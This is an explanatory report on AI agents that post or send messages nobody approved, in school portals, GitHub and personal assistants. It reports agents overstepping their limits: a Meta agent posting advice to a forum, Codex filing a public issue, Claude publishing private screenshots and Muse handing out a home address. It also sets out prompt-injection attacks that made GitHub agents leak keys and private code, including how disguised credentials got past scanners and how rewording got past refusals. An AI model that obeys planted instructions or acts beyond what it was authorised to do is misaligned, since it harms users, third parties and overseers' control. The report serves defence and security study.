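A school account gives a phisher a sender that readers trust and a list of people to write to. A student can usually look up much of the university in its email directory, and can often write to a whole class without knowing anyone's address. AI agents now reach these accounts in two ways. A school can turn on an agent for staff inside its course portal, and a student can log a browser agent in to the portal without asking the school.

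### What each account can reach

A course portal, or learning management system, is the website where a class finds its assignments, grades, discussions and messages. Canvas, from the US company Instructure, is one of the most widely used. According to the University of Maryland's *EMT manage student messaging permissions*, the default student role in Canvas can message instructors, teaching assistants and other students without restriction, including the whole class at once. Instructors at Maryland can change this so that students may write only to individual classmates. A student who wants to reach everyone must then select the names, which would put off most people in a large class, but a browser agent can do it quickly.

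Tacoma Community College's *How do I send a message to all course users in Conversations* tells students that they may be able to write to everyone in a course, everyone with a particular role, or a group, unless the college has restricted the feature. If there are more than 100 recipients, Canvas sends each of them an individual message. A phishing message to a large lecture course would therefore look like a private note, and classmates would probably have no shared thread in which to post a warning. University of Southern Indiana's *How to Use Messages* tells instructors that they and their students can also message an entire class in another portal.

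Schools can limit which messages a student's account can send. Instructure's *Canvas Course Role Permission* lists messaging an entire class and messaging individual members as separate permissions, so a school can block class-wide messages and still allow individual ones. Students without permission to message individual classmates can still write to their teachers. Posting announcements requires its own permission as well as permission to moderate discussions, which students normally don't have.

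Canvas also limits messages to people who share a course. In *messaging a student using Canvas' conversations api call*, a thread on Instructure's forum, ThomasDomas asked how to message a student outside any shared course and was told to enrol in the student's course or use school email. This restricts whom a student with four classes can message, but most of the restriction disappears if the whole school is enrolled in a library or orientation course. Email has no such limit, so a student's mailbox can be more dangerous than their portal account.

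An instructor's account can post announcements and send messages to every student in the instructor's courses. Students are used to doing what these messages ask, such as opening a link, downloading a file or signing in to a new service, but the same request would look odd from a classmate. An administrator's account may reach many courses or the entire institution. Most students may not know the administrator, but a message about passwords or enrolment would be more believable from an administrator than from anyone else.

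### An agent inside Canvas

In January 2026 Instructure released IgniteAI Agent, an assistant built into Canvas that carries out tasks a user describes in ordinary language. At first, only administrators in the United States and parts of Latin America could use it. Instructure's *IgniteAI Agent release notes 2026-01-17* (2026) list the permission as disabled by default, so a school had to turn it on. Instructors became eligible in March, and Instructure says anyone with a role based on administrator, teacher or designer can now receive access, but students can't. Instructors can opt out.

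Instructure extended its IgniteAI Agent to Europe, the Middle East and the Asia-Pacific region (*IgniteAI Agent release notes 2026-03-30*, 2026). The free trial it announced ran until the end of June in the United States and the end of September elsewhere, after which the Agent became part of a paid tier, Canvas Next.

The Agent can use more than 500 Canvas API endpoints, the addresses that software uses to fetch or change data in Canvas. In Instructure's *Canvas Next/IgniteAI Agent Demo Video*, Daniel Guillo, a solutions engineer at the company, stressed that these let the Agent take action as well as retrieve data. It can change due dates, build pages and assignments, and put students into groups. Instructure says it can also create announcements, draft and send messages to students, and manage discussions and conversation threads.

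To demonstrate a typical use, Guillo, who still teaches calculus, asked the Agent which students had scored under 70% on an assignment, had it create an easier version for them, and then asked it to send them a short message about the chance to improve their grades. Canvas would send the message to each student separately, in his name, and their replies would go to him. The students would have no particular reason to think software had written it. Canvas does not automatically label the Agent's output, although some institutions add their own note.

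In the same task, the Agent could do harm by mistake, without an attacker. It is normal for an instructor to message a student privately about a low score. If the Agent instead posted the message as an announcement and named the students, the whole class would learn who had done badly. The instructor has permission to do both, so Canvas would not block either.

An administrator's IgniteAI Agent can make a larger mistake because it can post an announcement to several courses from a single prompt, a feature introduced in Instructure's *IgniteAI Agent release notes 2026-03-02* (2026). Instructure's undated list of things the product cannot do still includes complex operations across large sets of courses, so either the multi-course announcement is an exception or the list is out of date.

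That list also states that the Agent will not act outside the user's permissions and will not change grades in the Gradebook. The rule on grades is stricter than the one on permissions, since many instructors are allowed to change grades themselves. Instructure explains that grading needs the utmost sensitivity. It has no similar rule against writing to an entire class, presumably because instructors want help with that.

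### What the instructor approves

In the demonstration, Guillo said that the Agent would always ask for approval before completing any action. According to Instructure's *IgniteAI Agent release notes 2026-03-23* (2026), the Agent displays a draft of the action and where it will happen, and the user chooses Approve or Reject. After an approved action, the Agent summarizes what it did. The buttons suggest that ordinary software enforces the pause, in which case planted text could not make the model skip it, but the release notes don't confirm this.

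Instructure's *Why You'll Love IgniteAI Agent* promises only that the Agent "checks in at key points", which is a looser safeguard than approval of every action. Sending a message to a class ought to count as a key point, but a school that relies on the approval step should test this rather than trust the marketing.

Canvas gives an extra warning for one type of action: when the Agent is about to overwrite existing content, the user has to confirm in a separate dialog box. The release notes describe no second warning for a message, even one addressed to hundreds of people, although an instructor can rebuild an overwritten page more easily than recall a message.

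When Guillo had the Agent build a module with eleven assignments, it asked for approval before creating each one and again before moving each one into place. He called this "a lot of babysitting" and said the team was working on batch approval, which would let a user approve a whole plan once. That is reasonable for moving assignments, but if it also covered messages, an instructor could approve a plan that included "notify the students" without seeing the text or the recipients. Instructure could avoid this by excluding anything that reaches students from batch approval.

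### Planted instructions in students' own writing

Instructure states that the Agent can't yet process uploaded files, fetch information from outside Canvas (including from the web), or connect to third-party tools. These limits block the methods that worked in earlier cases. A stranger's email can't redirect the Agent because it doesn't read the instructor's mailbox. Nor can a comment on X or an altered document on GitHub, since both are outside Canvas, or an infected PDF, since the Agent can't process uploads.

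The Agent also acts only when the user prompts it, and it stops if the user refreshes the page or moves to another, so a message that arrives overnight can't start it. During the demonstration, product manager Olivia Quito said that it has no memory from one conversation to the next. A bad instruction would therefore have to be in Canvas when the Agent looked there, and an attacker couldn't get the Agent to save one and obey it a week later, as happened to Ash.

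Hidden text from outside Canvas might still reach the Agent, because people copy things into Canvas. Guillo built his lesson from a transcript of his own recordings, which he had put on a Canvas page. An instructor could just as easily paste in a handout from a website, including any text hidden in it. The limit on outside content applies to how the Agent gets its text, so text pasted into a course page counts as inside content.

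Students also write many discussion replies and messages to their teachers in Canvas, and the Agent very probably reads some of them. In its launch announcement of 12 March, Instructure (2026) listed "discussion reviews" among the routine tasks the Agent helps automate, which presumably requires reading the replies.

A student, or someone using a student's stolen account, could plant an instruction in a discussion reply. If the instructor then asks the Agent to go through the discussion and remind students who haven't posted, the reply could mislead the Agent into drafting a message or announcement the instructor never intended and asking for approval.

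This is an inference from what Instructure has published about the product. There appears to be no public test of whether the Agent would obey such text, and a well-trained model might ignore it. Instructure or a university could test this in a practice course with no real students.

If it did work, the student could get an announcement posted, which Canvas's permissions are meant to prevent. The instructor's Agent can post announcements, and it acts with the instructor's permissions no matter who wrote the text that prompted it. David C's phrase "confusable deputy" fits this well. The Agent would still be respecting role-based access, as Instructure promises, because Canvas would treat the announcement as the instructor's.

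The approval step would be the main defence. It should catch anything bizarre, but it would be less likely to catch a small change to a message the instructor was expecting. An instructor who asked for a reminder about the week's discussion may not notice that it contains an extra link. Students who planted text would also risk being identified, since Canvas displays the author of an ordinary reply and the text may stay there as evidence. That risk wouldn't deter someone using another person's account.

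The model also matters, and Instructure's materials list two, both from Anthropic. The information panel in the demonstration listed Claude Haiku 4.5, while the release notes of 30 March listed the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2. A good test result for one would be weak evidence about the other, so a school would need to know which model its instructors were using and whether Instructure had since replaced it.

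Canvas has other AI features that read students' writing with much less at stake. Instructure's *How do I use IgniteAI Insights for Discussions* describes a tool that helps educators judge the relevance and quality of replies. A student who plants an instruction for the AI in a reply might get an undeserved score, but the tool fills in a dashboard for the instructor rather than writing to the class.

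Instructure plans to loosen several of the Agent's limits. Guillo said that file uploads were coming. Quito said that the company was building connections to selected partners' products through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking models to outside tools. Memory between conversations was under discussion. Each change would make the Agent more useful but would also reopen a route that is closed today. File uploads are the clearest example, since instructors constantly receive files from students.

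### Agents that students log in themselves

Browser agents already have the outside access that Instructure's Agent lacks. A school can switch off every AI feature in Canvas without affecting an agent in the student's browser.

Most demonstrations of these agents in Canvas are about cheating, but they also show that an agent can act in a student's name there. Anna Mills, who teaches reading and writing online, tested Perplexity's Comet browser in a free Canvas account with no real student data. She writes in *The time to reckon with AI agents in digital learning spaces* that it "jumped right into completing quizzes." She adds that such agents can also write and submit discussion posts. The University of Missouri System notes that Mills has tried both Comet and Atlas with Canvas discussions, and that in a demonstration by David Wiley, OpenAI's agent logged in, checked the to-do list, took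 a quiz and wrote a short assignment.

Discussion posts are a greater concern than quizzes for unintended messages because quiz answers go to the instructor, while classmates read a post, reply to it and take it for the student's own view. A student who tells an agent to finish everything due today has authorised a post without knowing what it will contain. It might disclose something personal from another browser tab or insult a classmate, and the student would find out from the replies.

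In early 2026, Companion.AI advertised a product called Einstein that would log in to Canvas every day, take part in discussions and reply to the student's peers, all without supervision. Landymore's *New AI Agent Logs Directly Into College Platform Canvas* cautioned that it was unclear whether the company's claims were true. The product's page soon came down. According to Times Higher Education's *Strange case of ‘Einstein AI’ spotlights chatbot concerns*, founder Advait Paliwal attributed this to a legal demand from the company that licenses Einstein's name. Such a trademark demand wouldn't stop a competitor with a different name.

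The Missouri guidance also mentions a case on the teaching side, in which Comet "is said to have" logged in to Canvas and begun grading and writing feedback without being asked. If that happened in a live course, students could have received comments that their instructor had neither written nor requested. The guidance gives no date, institution or witness, so this is hearsay, though it resembles unrequested actions that researchers have recorded in other tests.

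None of these demonstrations involved an attacker, and nobody appears to have shown a planted instruction making a student's browser agent write to a class through Canvas. But the parts of such an attack all exist. Zenity used a comment on X to make Atlas reach the user's WhatsApp contacts, and a student logged in to Canvas has a contact list there too. As in Zenity's attack, the task the student gives the agent could be unrelated to messaging, such as looking up a source for an essay.

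A planted instruction could also spread between students through a discussion board. If several students in a class use agents to keep up with the reading, one post would reach all those agents, and any that obeyed could repost it elsewhere. This is only a possibility, and the agents in *Agents of Chaos* refused to spread a similar post on Moltbook.

### What schools have warned of and asked for

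The University of Toronto's *AI on autopilot* (October 2025) warned that attackers could hide instructions in a forum comment or the abstract of a research article, and that an agent might follow them without the user's knowledge. It also noted that an agent could post to a discussion board, and that a compromised agent could expose grades or details of students' disability accommodations. The university recommends keeping AI browsers away from student records and requiring a final confirmation for important tasks.

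The University of Missouri System is stricter and tells its members not to open Canvas with an unapproved agent at all, partly because an agent might collect restricted information such as the class roster. The university can't easily tell who is breaking this rule.

This explains why several institutions have asked Instructure itself to block agents. On 31 October 2025, Foothill College Academic Senate's *Urgent Feature Request to Prevent Agentic AI Systems from Accessing Canvas* (2025) asked its Californian college district to press for Canvas to detect and block automated activity that imitates a student, stop outside agents from connecting to student accounts, and give administrators a way to monitor patterns of AI use. According to the letter, agents can post to discussions and complete quizzes and assignments without the student.

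The following month, California Virtual Campus' *Safeguarding Academic Integrity in the Age of Agentic AI* (2025) reported that the organization had raised the matter with Instructure's executives. The organization also wanted detection and blocking tools, and agreements with AI companies to keep agents away from parts of Canvas. But it conceded that no single technical solution existed. Agents can appear to a website as an ordinary browser such as Chrome, and the work they submit looks mostly like a person's.

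Canvas users can create an access token, a long code that lets a program use their account without the login page. California Virtual Campus advises colleges to eliminate student tokens except where they are absolutely necessary. This would help with unintended messages immediately by cutting off agents that depend on tokens, but an agent that clicks through the website in the student's session would still have access.

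The same gap weakens multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity at login. The second proof makes a stolen password less useful to an intruder, but a browser agent starts work after the student has logged in.

Instructure has responded cautiously to these requests. In a reply to *Block AI Agents from Logging in to Canvas*, a proposal on its community forum, staff member Renee Carney distinguished between programs that use tokens and agents that work inside a legitimate session. Schools could already restrict the tokens. For the agents, Carney pointed to lockdown browsers, which limit what a student can open during an exam, and to assignments on which AI is less helpful.

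Lockdown browsers and better assignments address cheating, but they don't stop an agent from messaging the class after the exam. Carney also wrote that agents in Canvas create no new exposure under FERPA, the US student privacy law, and that the issue is more one of setting permissions correctly. A student's agent sees only what the student could see, but many agents send that information to the company that runs the model, and classmates on the roster never agreed to that.

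Yun_Moh_at_RTC submitted the idea in *Block AI Agents from Logging in on Behalf of Students* twice, and the moderator explained that the older copy was closed in favour of the newer one. Some educators believe that Instructure dismissed the idea outright, because the older copy carried the status "Will Not Consider". That label is poor evidence of a refusal, though the moderator's explanation doesn't mean that Instructure intends to build the feature.

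Mills proposes that AI companies share the burden, either by instructing their agents not to do work in student accounts or by labelling them so that a portal can recognise and limit them. Labelling seems more valuable for messaging, because Canvas could then let an agent read the syllabus but not write to the class. A total ban would also stop a student from using an agent to collect due dates. But only cooperative companies would label their agents, and the maker of a tool like Einstein would have good reason not to.

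Schools have more control over Instructure's own AI features. Rutgers announced in *Temporary pause on IgniteAI features in Canvas* (February 2026) that it had disabled IgniteAI while two groups reviewed its implications for teaching, privacy and intellectual property. The features described in the notice were search, discussion summaries and translation, none of which sends a message unprompted. Rutgers would presumably review an agent that can post announcements even more closely.

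### How far one message could travel

The warnings from Toronto, Missouri and California describe what agents could do or have done in demonstrations. None cites a case of a hijacked agent sending spam or phishing from a real school account. Human intruders did the equivalent in October 2025, when they sent fraudulent mass emails from University of Pennsylvania addresses.

If an agent sends one phishing message to a lecture course of 300 students, the expected number who click is 15 at a 5% click rate and 3 at a 1% rate. These rates are illustrative assumptions. The true rate would depend on the wording, the time of day and above all the apparent sender, and an instructor's name should raise it.

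An attacker may need only one student to click. If a message goes to 300 students and each independently has a 1% chance of clicking, the chance that at least one does is about 95% (1 − 0.99^300). In a seminar of 20, it is about 18%. Students don't really act independently, because one who spots the fraud may warn the others, but the warning has to reach them before they open the message.

The size of the list therefore matters, and a school can change it quickly. If students can write only to individual classmates, an agent that messages five people before anyone notices has about a 5% chance of catching at least one of them, at the same 1% rate. However, a student who finds an error in the homework can then no longer tell the whole class at once.

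## Private code posted in public GitHub threads

GitHub is a website where many programmers store and discuss their code. The same account often holds both public and private projects, and anyone on the internet can read the comments on a public one. Since 2025, researchers have repeatedly got AI agents to copy private material into GitHub's public threads.

### Who can read and write on GitHub

A GitHub repository holds a project's files and the history of changes to them. Anyone can read a public repository, but only people the owner has given access can read a private one. A company might keep a tool it wants others to use in a public repository and the code for its main product in a private one.

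GitHub users report bugs and request features in threads called issues, where others can comment. A pull request is a proposed change to the code, with its own comment thread. In a public repository, anyone with a free account can normally open an issue, comment or propose a change, but only people with write access can accept the change into the project. Open-source projects depend on these contributions from strangers. However, a stranger can also use an issue, comment or pull request to plant an instruction where a project's agent will read it.

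### A request to fix a Pac-Man game

On 26 May 2025, Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* described the first widely discussed attack of this kind. Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner, researchers at the security company, connected Anthropic's Claude Desktop to a GitHub account through GitHub's MCP server, which gives models tools for working on the site. They had set up a public repository with a simple Pac-Man game and several private ones with personal information. They then planted an instruction in an issue on the public one.

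According to the AI Incident Database's copy of *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025), the user only asked Claude to look at the game's issues and address them. Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model, worked through the issues until it reached the planted instruction. It then read the private repositories and posted what it found in a pull request on the public one, including the names of private projects, the user's salary and a plan to move to South America.

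Addressing an issue often means opening a pull request, so the user had more or less asked for one but did not intend its contents. Claude Desktop asks the user to confirm each action by default, but Invariant noted that many users choose "Always Allow" and stop watching. Even a user who still checked each action would have expected a pull request on the Pac-Man game, and would have had to read its text to see the problem.

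Invariant concluded that GitHub could not fix this by patching its server, because every tool had worked as designed. The company recommended using software to limit each session to one repository. Claude could then have read the issues and repaired the game, but the software would have blocked its first attempt to open a private repository. The rule makes work harder for programmers whose changes span several repositories. Invariant had a product for enforcing the rule, though it is simple enough for others to copy.

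In August, GitHub (2025) added a different safeguard, which checks agents' tool calls on public repositories for credentials such as access keys. This helps when an agent is about to paste a key into a comment, but it would not have stopped the Pac-Man leak, because a salary doesn't look like a credential.

### Agents that a stranger can start

Invariant's attack could not work until the user asked about the issues. Many projects now run agents that start automatically through GitHub Actions, the site's automation service. Maintainers write a workflow, a file listing jobs to run in response to events such as a new issue. GitHub runs the jobs on a temporary computer called a runner. Programmers have long used workflows to test code, and some workflows now include an AI agent that reviews pull requests or answers issues.

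The runner often holds credentials, including the API key for the AI model and a token for making changes on GitHub. A stranger can therefore open an issue and have its text read by an agent with access to credentials worth stealing, without anyone at the project doing anything.

In April 2026 the security researcher Aonan Guan published "Comment and Control", an attack that worked against agents from three companies. SecurityWeek's *Claude Code, Gemini CLI, GitHub Copilot Agents Vulnerable to Prompt Injection* credits Zhengyu Liu and Gavin Zhong of Johns Hopkins University with assisting. In an account preserved in ThreatCluster's *Comment And Control Prompt Injection Credential Theft* (2026), Guan explains that the attacker needs no outside server because the instruction arrives through GitHub and the stolen credentials leave the same way.

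Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, which checks pull requests for security flaws, followed an instruction in a pull request's title and posted the project's Anthropic key and GitHub token in a comment as a security finding. The credentials also appeared in the workflow's log, so deleting the comment would not have removed them. Google's Gemini CLI Action posted its own key in a public comment on an issue.

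GitHub's Copilot agent was harder to attack than the other two. Someone at the project first had to assign it the issue, but that person saw only a harmless request because GitHub's web page doesn't display the text that held the planted instruction. Copilot also had three defences that the others lacked. One kept credentials from the commands it ran, another scanned its work for secrets, and a firewall limited which sites it could contact. Guan got past all three. The first protected credentials from only some of the running programs, and the scanner looked for known patterns that the disguised credentials no longer matched. The firewall had to allow GitHub because Copilot publishes code there. Copilot put four credentials in a file and included it in a pull request.

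The attack doesn't work on every project with an agent, because GitHub by default withholds a project's secrets from workflows that an outsider's pull request starts. Some maintainers override this default, but Guan doesn't say how many.

The three companies paid Guan's team modest rewards. Anthropic rated the flaw 9.4 out of 10 for severity and paid $100. It blocked one command used in the attack and added warnings to its documentation, but said the product "is not designed to be hardened against prompt injection". Guan pointed out that another command would give the same result. Google paid $1,337, and Guan mentions no specific fix. GitHub first dismissed the Copilot report as a known issue that it could not reproduce. After Guan sent evidence from Copilot's code, GitHub reopened the report, paid $500 and said it was exploring further restrictions.

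The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties* reported that none of the companies had published a security advisory or listed the flaws in the public catalogue of vulnerabilities. A maintainer running an older version might therefore not know to update.

### What Microsoft found in a lab and in public

In June 2026 Microsoft, which owns GitHub, described a similar flaw in Claude Code GitHub Action, a more general Anthropic product that can review code, answer comments and make changes. Anthropic had isolated the tool that runs commands so that it could not access the runner's credentials, but the tool that reads files ran outside that isolation. In a lab test, a planted instruction led Claude to read the project's Anthropic key and output it in a disguised form that got past both Claude's caution and GitHub's scanner.

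Microsoft reported the flaw on 29 April, and Anthropic fixed it six days later by blocking access to the sensitive system files. The response was much faster and more complete than the response to Guan's report, but it blocked only one way of getting the key, and the agent remained as vulnerable to planted instructions as before.

Microsoft began this research after seeing other people try prompt injection on public repositories, against workflows that used several companies' models. In one case, somebody opened an issue on a copy of a major open-source project's documentation. They disguised it as a feature request and used it to tell the project's agent to add hidden malicious code to a page. The agent found the page and added the code. If a maintainer had accepted the change and published the page, the code would have run in visitors' browsers and tried to steal their login sessions.

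Microsoft believes this person was using the copy to find out which attacks worked before disclosing or exploiting them, so it is unclear whether they were preparing a crime or doing research. Either way, an outsider got an agent to propose malicious code, and the attack needed no private information.

### GitLost

Microsoft recommended that maintainers look to the design of GitHub Agentic Workflows for stronger protection. This newer GitHub product lets a team describe a job in ordinary language for an agent to carry out using Claude or Copilot. GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), published in March, had presented the product's isolation, limits on agent output, and detailed logs as ways to run agents safely.

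Levi's *GitLost*, published by the security company Noma on 6 July, describes an attack on one of these workflows. Noma's researchers tested a workflow that started when someone assigned an issue. The agent read the issue's title and text and could post a comment in reply. It also had permission to read the organisation's other repositories, including private ones.

The researchers opened a public issue that looked like a routine request from a sales executive. An automated rule assigned the issue, which started the agent. The agent fetched the README files, which introduce a project, from one public and one private repository and posted their contents in a public comment. Levi emphasises that an attacker would only need to open an issue and wait, with no coding skill or access to the organisation.

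GitHub had safeguards against this, but Levi kept trying variations until a small change in wording got the model to comply. Ash's refusals in *Agents of Chaos* had failed in much the same way against a researcher who could keep rewriting a document. Limits on output didn't help either, because the agent used a comment tool that the workflow was supposed to have.

Noma calls GitLost a critical vulnerability in GitHub's product, while Expert Insights' *Researchers Trick Misconfigured GitHub AI Agent Into Leaking a Private Repo* (2026) puts part of the blame on the workflow's configuration. Both descriptions seem fair. An agent that answers public issues rarely needs to read every private repository, and an organisation that withheld this permission would not have leaked private code in this attack. But GitHub's safeguards were meant to protect organisations that had granted it, and they failed.

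GitLost exposed a README in repositories that Noma had set up for the test. The same read access would normally cover source code too, so a real organisation could expose much more. According to The Next Web's *‘GitLost’*, the researchers said that no code change could fix the flaw, and GitHub had not documented the risk. Noma sells access controls for AI agents, so it has a reason to emphasise that GitHub can't solve the problem. Changing the workflow's permissions would solve this case without Noma's product.

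### Whether anyone has used these attacks

Two months after Noma's post, Cross (2026) wrote in *GitHub Prompt Injection Exposed Private Repos via Issues* that there were no confirmed reports of real attackers using GitLost. The Pac-Man leak, Comment and Control, and Microsoft's lab test were also demonstrations. The AI Incident Database includes Invariant's post among its reports, but that entry doesn't involve a victim.

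The lack of known victims is only mildly reassuring. A private file in a public comment would be easy to spot, but a disguised key in a workflow log would be much harder to spot, and an attacker who uses it later may leave no obvious link to the agent. Microsoft has observed outsiders trying planted instructions on public projects.

### Three ordinary abilities

Soon after Invariant published its attack, the software developer Simon Willison described it in *GitHub MCP Exploited* as an example of the "lethal trifecta". An agent is vulnerable if it can access private data, reads text that an attacker may have written, and can send data out. On GitHub, data often leaves through a public comment or pull request.

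Human maintainers routinely read private code and answer strangers' bug reports, and they know which information has to stay inside the company. An agent may instead follow a stranger's instruction to post it publicly, and the comment tool works the same way whatever the comment contains.

An attacker needs all three abilities to get private material out through a public thread, so removing any one of them prevents the leak.

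| Ability removed | Why the leak stops | Useful work lost |
|---|---|---|
| Private reading | The agent has nothing private to post | It can't check a public bug report against private code or internal plans |
| Untrusted input | A stranger's instruction never reaches the agent | It can't sort or answer reports from the public |
| Public writing | The agent can write only where insiders will see it | Someone has to review and post every public reply |

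For an agent that answers the public, access to private code is usually the easiest capability to give up. Most bug reports about a public project concern code that is already public, and an employee can handle the rest. An agent that works on an internal product has little need to read public issues, so the company should instead keep strangers' text away from it.

Microsoft similarly recommends, under the name "Agents Rule of Two", that a workflow should never combine all three of untrusted input, access to secrets or sensitive systems, and the ability to change things or communicate externally.

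Each ability in the rule can take forms that are easy to miss. The private material in Comment and Control was on the runner rather than in another repository, so Invariant's limit of one repository per session would not have protected it. Guan sees a conflict because the agent needs a key to run and needs to read strangers' text to be useful. A separate program could hold the key and send the agent's requests to the model, so the agent would never see the key. Public writing also includes more than comments. Copilot leaked its credentials in a file, so removing its comment tool would not have prevented the leak.

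The Rule of Two also covers leaks better than other unintended posts. The agent that added malicious code to the documentation needed only untrusted input and the ability to propose a change, and the rule allows that combination. An attacker would also need no private data to make an agent insult a contributor or announce that a project was closing. Those cases need a person to review what the agent writes, or tighter limits on what it can post.

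### Thirteen thousand screenshots without an attacker

An agent can also leak private material without any input from a stranger. In September 2026, Glow's *PixelLeak* reported more than 13,000 internal images on public GitHub pages, posted from the accounts of developers at over 300 organisations. Unlike the demonstrations, this was a real exposure. In one case, an agent used by a manufacturer's employee had posted a utility company's billing records, which were still public when Glow notified the manufacturer.

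In the cases Glow investigated, a developer had changed how a program looked and asked an agent to include before-and-after screenshots for colleagues to review. GitHub's tool for attaching images works in a web browser, but coding agents mostly use text commands. The agents instead put the images in a public repository, where they would display properly.

Glow reproduced the problem with Claude Code running Opus 5 and a private version of the game Minesweeper. The agent noted in its recorded reasoning that the project was private and that images stored there would appear broken to reviewers. It also understood that it should add no extra files to the project. It created a new public repository so that reviewers could see the screenshots without files being added to the project, and it apparently gave no weight to who else could see them. The developer had authorised showing the screenshots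 to colleagues, so publishing them exceeded that permission.

In early July, agents working for several engineers at one software vendor began publishing screenshots as a workaround. Within a week, more than a dozen agents had saved the method as a routine step for every development task. They uploaded over a thousand images and recordings, with descriptions of features weeks or months from release.

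Glow, which sells security software for employees' computers, doesn't show that agents chose to publish all 13,000 images. Developers at about a third of the affected organisations used gitshot, a small program that publishes screenshots for code reviews, and people can run it themselves. Glow also counted what was publicly available, not what outsiders downloaded.

Blocking untrusted input would not have helped here, because the instruction came from the agent's own user. The agent needed to read private data for the task, so it makes sense to restrict what it can write publicly. A company might try to do this through the settings of its own GitHub organisation, but in 93% of the cases the images were in a repository under an employee's personal username, where those settings don't apply. The restriction has to be on the agent itself, for example a coded limit that stops it from creating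 a public repository or uploading to one without the developer's approval.

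## Forum replies and emails nobody approved

The coding agents that published screenshots on GitHub were doing ordinary work for their own users, and no outsider had interfered. Similar things happened in 2026 on a company forum, in another GitHub thread and in messages from personal assistants. Meta confirmed one of these cases, but the only evidence for another is a set of screenshots that nobody has verified.

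### The answer on Meta's forum

In March 2026 a Meta employee posted a technical question on an internal discussion forum. An engineer asked an in-house AI agent to analyse the question, and the agent posted its answer on the forum without the engineer's approval. The Information first reported this, drawing on internal communications and an incident report.

The advice was wrong, and an employee who followed it set off a chain of events that let other staff see company and user data they weren't authorised to see. The exposure lasted nearly two hours according to The Decoder's *A rogue AI agent caused a serious security incident at Meta*, though ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* puts it at more than two. Meta rated the incident "Sev 1", its second-highest severity level.

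According to a Verge report quoted in Slashdot's *Rogue AI Triggers Serious Security Incident At Meta* (2026), only the engineer who requested the analysis was supposed to see the agent's answer. The agent published it without the engineer's review, and the engineer might have decided to discard it. It was unclear whether the engineer planned to post the answer later, but the agent overreached either way, because the engineer had authorised only an analysis.

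The evidence for this case is good. The summary in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1471* (2026) uses words such as "reportedly" and "allegedly", but Meta confirmed the incident to The Information, and Meta spokesperson Tracy Clayton discussed the agent's part in it with The Verge.

### What the agent did and what people did next

Clayton played down the agent's role. "The agent took no action aside from providing a response to a question," Clayton told The Verge, adding that the engineer who acted on the response could have avoided the incident by knowing better or doing other checks. The agent didn't change anyone's access to data. A person did, after reading bad advice that a human colleague could also have given. But Clayton's description leaves out that the agent, whose task was to answer the engineer, also answered the whole forum without being asked.

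Clayton also said that the employee dealing with the agent knew it was a bot, citing a disclaimer in the post's footer and the employee's own reply in the thread. The reader at Meta apparently knew this and followed the advice anyway, unlike someone fooled by a phishing message from a friend's account, who is wrong about who is writing. A label on an agent's post is useful, but it doesn't show whether the post is correct, and a reader may assume that a colleague has already checked it.

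An approval step might not have prevented the exposure, because the engineer might have found the answer convincing and approved the post. But it would have given the engineer a chance to stop the post, and The Verge suggested that a human might have done more testing before sharing the answer.

Meta's severity rating measures the data exposure. If the advice had been right, the employee would have fixed the problem, and the unapproved post would probably never have reached the press. Known incidents are therefore mostly the ones that ended badly, so they can't show how often agents post without asking. Measuring that takes controlled tests.

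The data exposure is not in dispute. Meta's statement that "no user data was mishandled" denied only that the data was misused. The Decoder reports that the company found no evidence of anyone exploiting the access or making data public.

### A bug report filed overnight

A developer who goes by nibzard describes a similar experience on GitHub in *AI Agent Filed an Issue As Me*. He was testing firmware, the software built into a device, in Wokwi, a program that imitates the hardware. His firmware stalled during start-up, while a simple sample program ran normally. He left Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, to work on the problem overnight. By morning it had failed to find the cause and had used his GitHub account to file a public issue in Wokwi's repository.

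An agent working for nibzard filed a bug report with Wokwi without his approval. The report was decent, with steps to reproduce the fault and logs from both the failing firmware and the working sample. Wokwi's maintainer, Uri Shaked, took it seriously enough to ask whether nibzard had found the answer, and nibzard had to explain that an agent had written it. Shaked was gracious and said he wanted to learn how people use Wokwi with coding agents. nibzard said he was lucky, because another maintainer might have treated the issue as spam or banned him. The agent had also published logs, file paths and details of his setup, which in a different project could have included secrets.

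nibzard blames the way he had set up permissions. The agent could run commands, and he had given it one command-line tool for testing firmware and another for working with GitHub. Testing the firmware affects nothing outside the developer's own project, while filing an issue puts a message in front of strangers with the developer's name on it. The permission made no distinction between them. In his words, "can run commands" had become equal to "can post publicly as me." GitHub's tool added no obstacle of its own, since it published the issue without a preview, a confirmation or any note that an agent was the author.

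As his one precaution, nibzard ran the agent in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that keeps a program away from the rest of the real one. That can protect the owner's files from an agent's mistakes, but his GitHub credentials were available inside the virtual machine, so the agent could still post under his name.

nibzard writes that he wanted the agent to be able to "even escalate problems when stuck," which makes its mistake less clear-cut. When engineers suspect a fault in someone else's software, they often escalate by filing an issue. The agent arguably did what he had set it up to do, and he had never decided whether escalating meant waking him or writing to Wokwi. He calls this his own oversight, which seems fair.

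The issue and the conversation with Shaked are public, so there is little doubt that the post was made. The claim that the agent wrote it without approval rests on nibzard's word. His account is more believable because he gave Shaked the same explanation in the thread, when it was embarrassing to do so.

nibzard suggests giving agents their own GitHub accounts, among other changes. Shaked would then have known from the start that he was answering a bot, but the issue would still have appeared. The change nibzard considers most important is that agents should draft public messages and people should publish them.

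### A keyboard for sale

Meta launched Muse, a personal AI agent for adults, on 8 September 2026. Meta said in the announcement, quoted in the Winnipeg Free Press article *Meta launches personal AI agent, Muse, emphasizes safety and privacy* (2026), that once a person shares a goal, Muse "advances the work on its own" and can "negotiate on their behalf."

Later that month Matt Robb, a Toronto content creator who reviews consumer technology, listed a computer keyboard on Facebook Marketplace and let Muse handle the sale as an experiment. Grantham-Philips (2026), in *AI agents are only as good as the personal information you share*, reported for the Associated Press that Muse accepted a buyer's offer, agreed to a pickup and gave out Robb's home address. Within a day, the buyer, whom Robb knew nothing about, arrived outside his house late at night, and Muse wrote "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's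 account.

Robb later learned that Muse had shared his pickup address because he had chosen "always allow" when he first connected it to his Marketplace profile, which contained the address. He had assumed the agent would still check with him before accepting an offer or telling anyone where he lived.

According to SiliconANGLE, a component called the Sentinel handles all of Muse's dealings with the outside world, and the agent can't override it. The Sentinel looks for an existing policy that authorises an action, and asks the user only if it can't find one. Robb's "always allow" very probably counted as such a policy. If so, the safeguard worked as designed when it let the address through, because Robb had given his approval weeks or days before he knew what it would cover.

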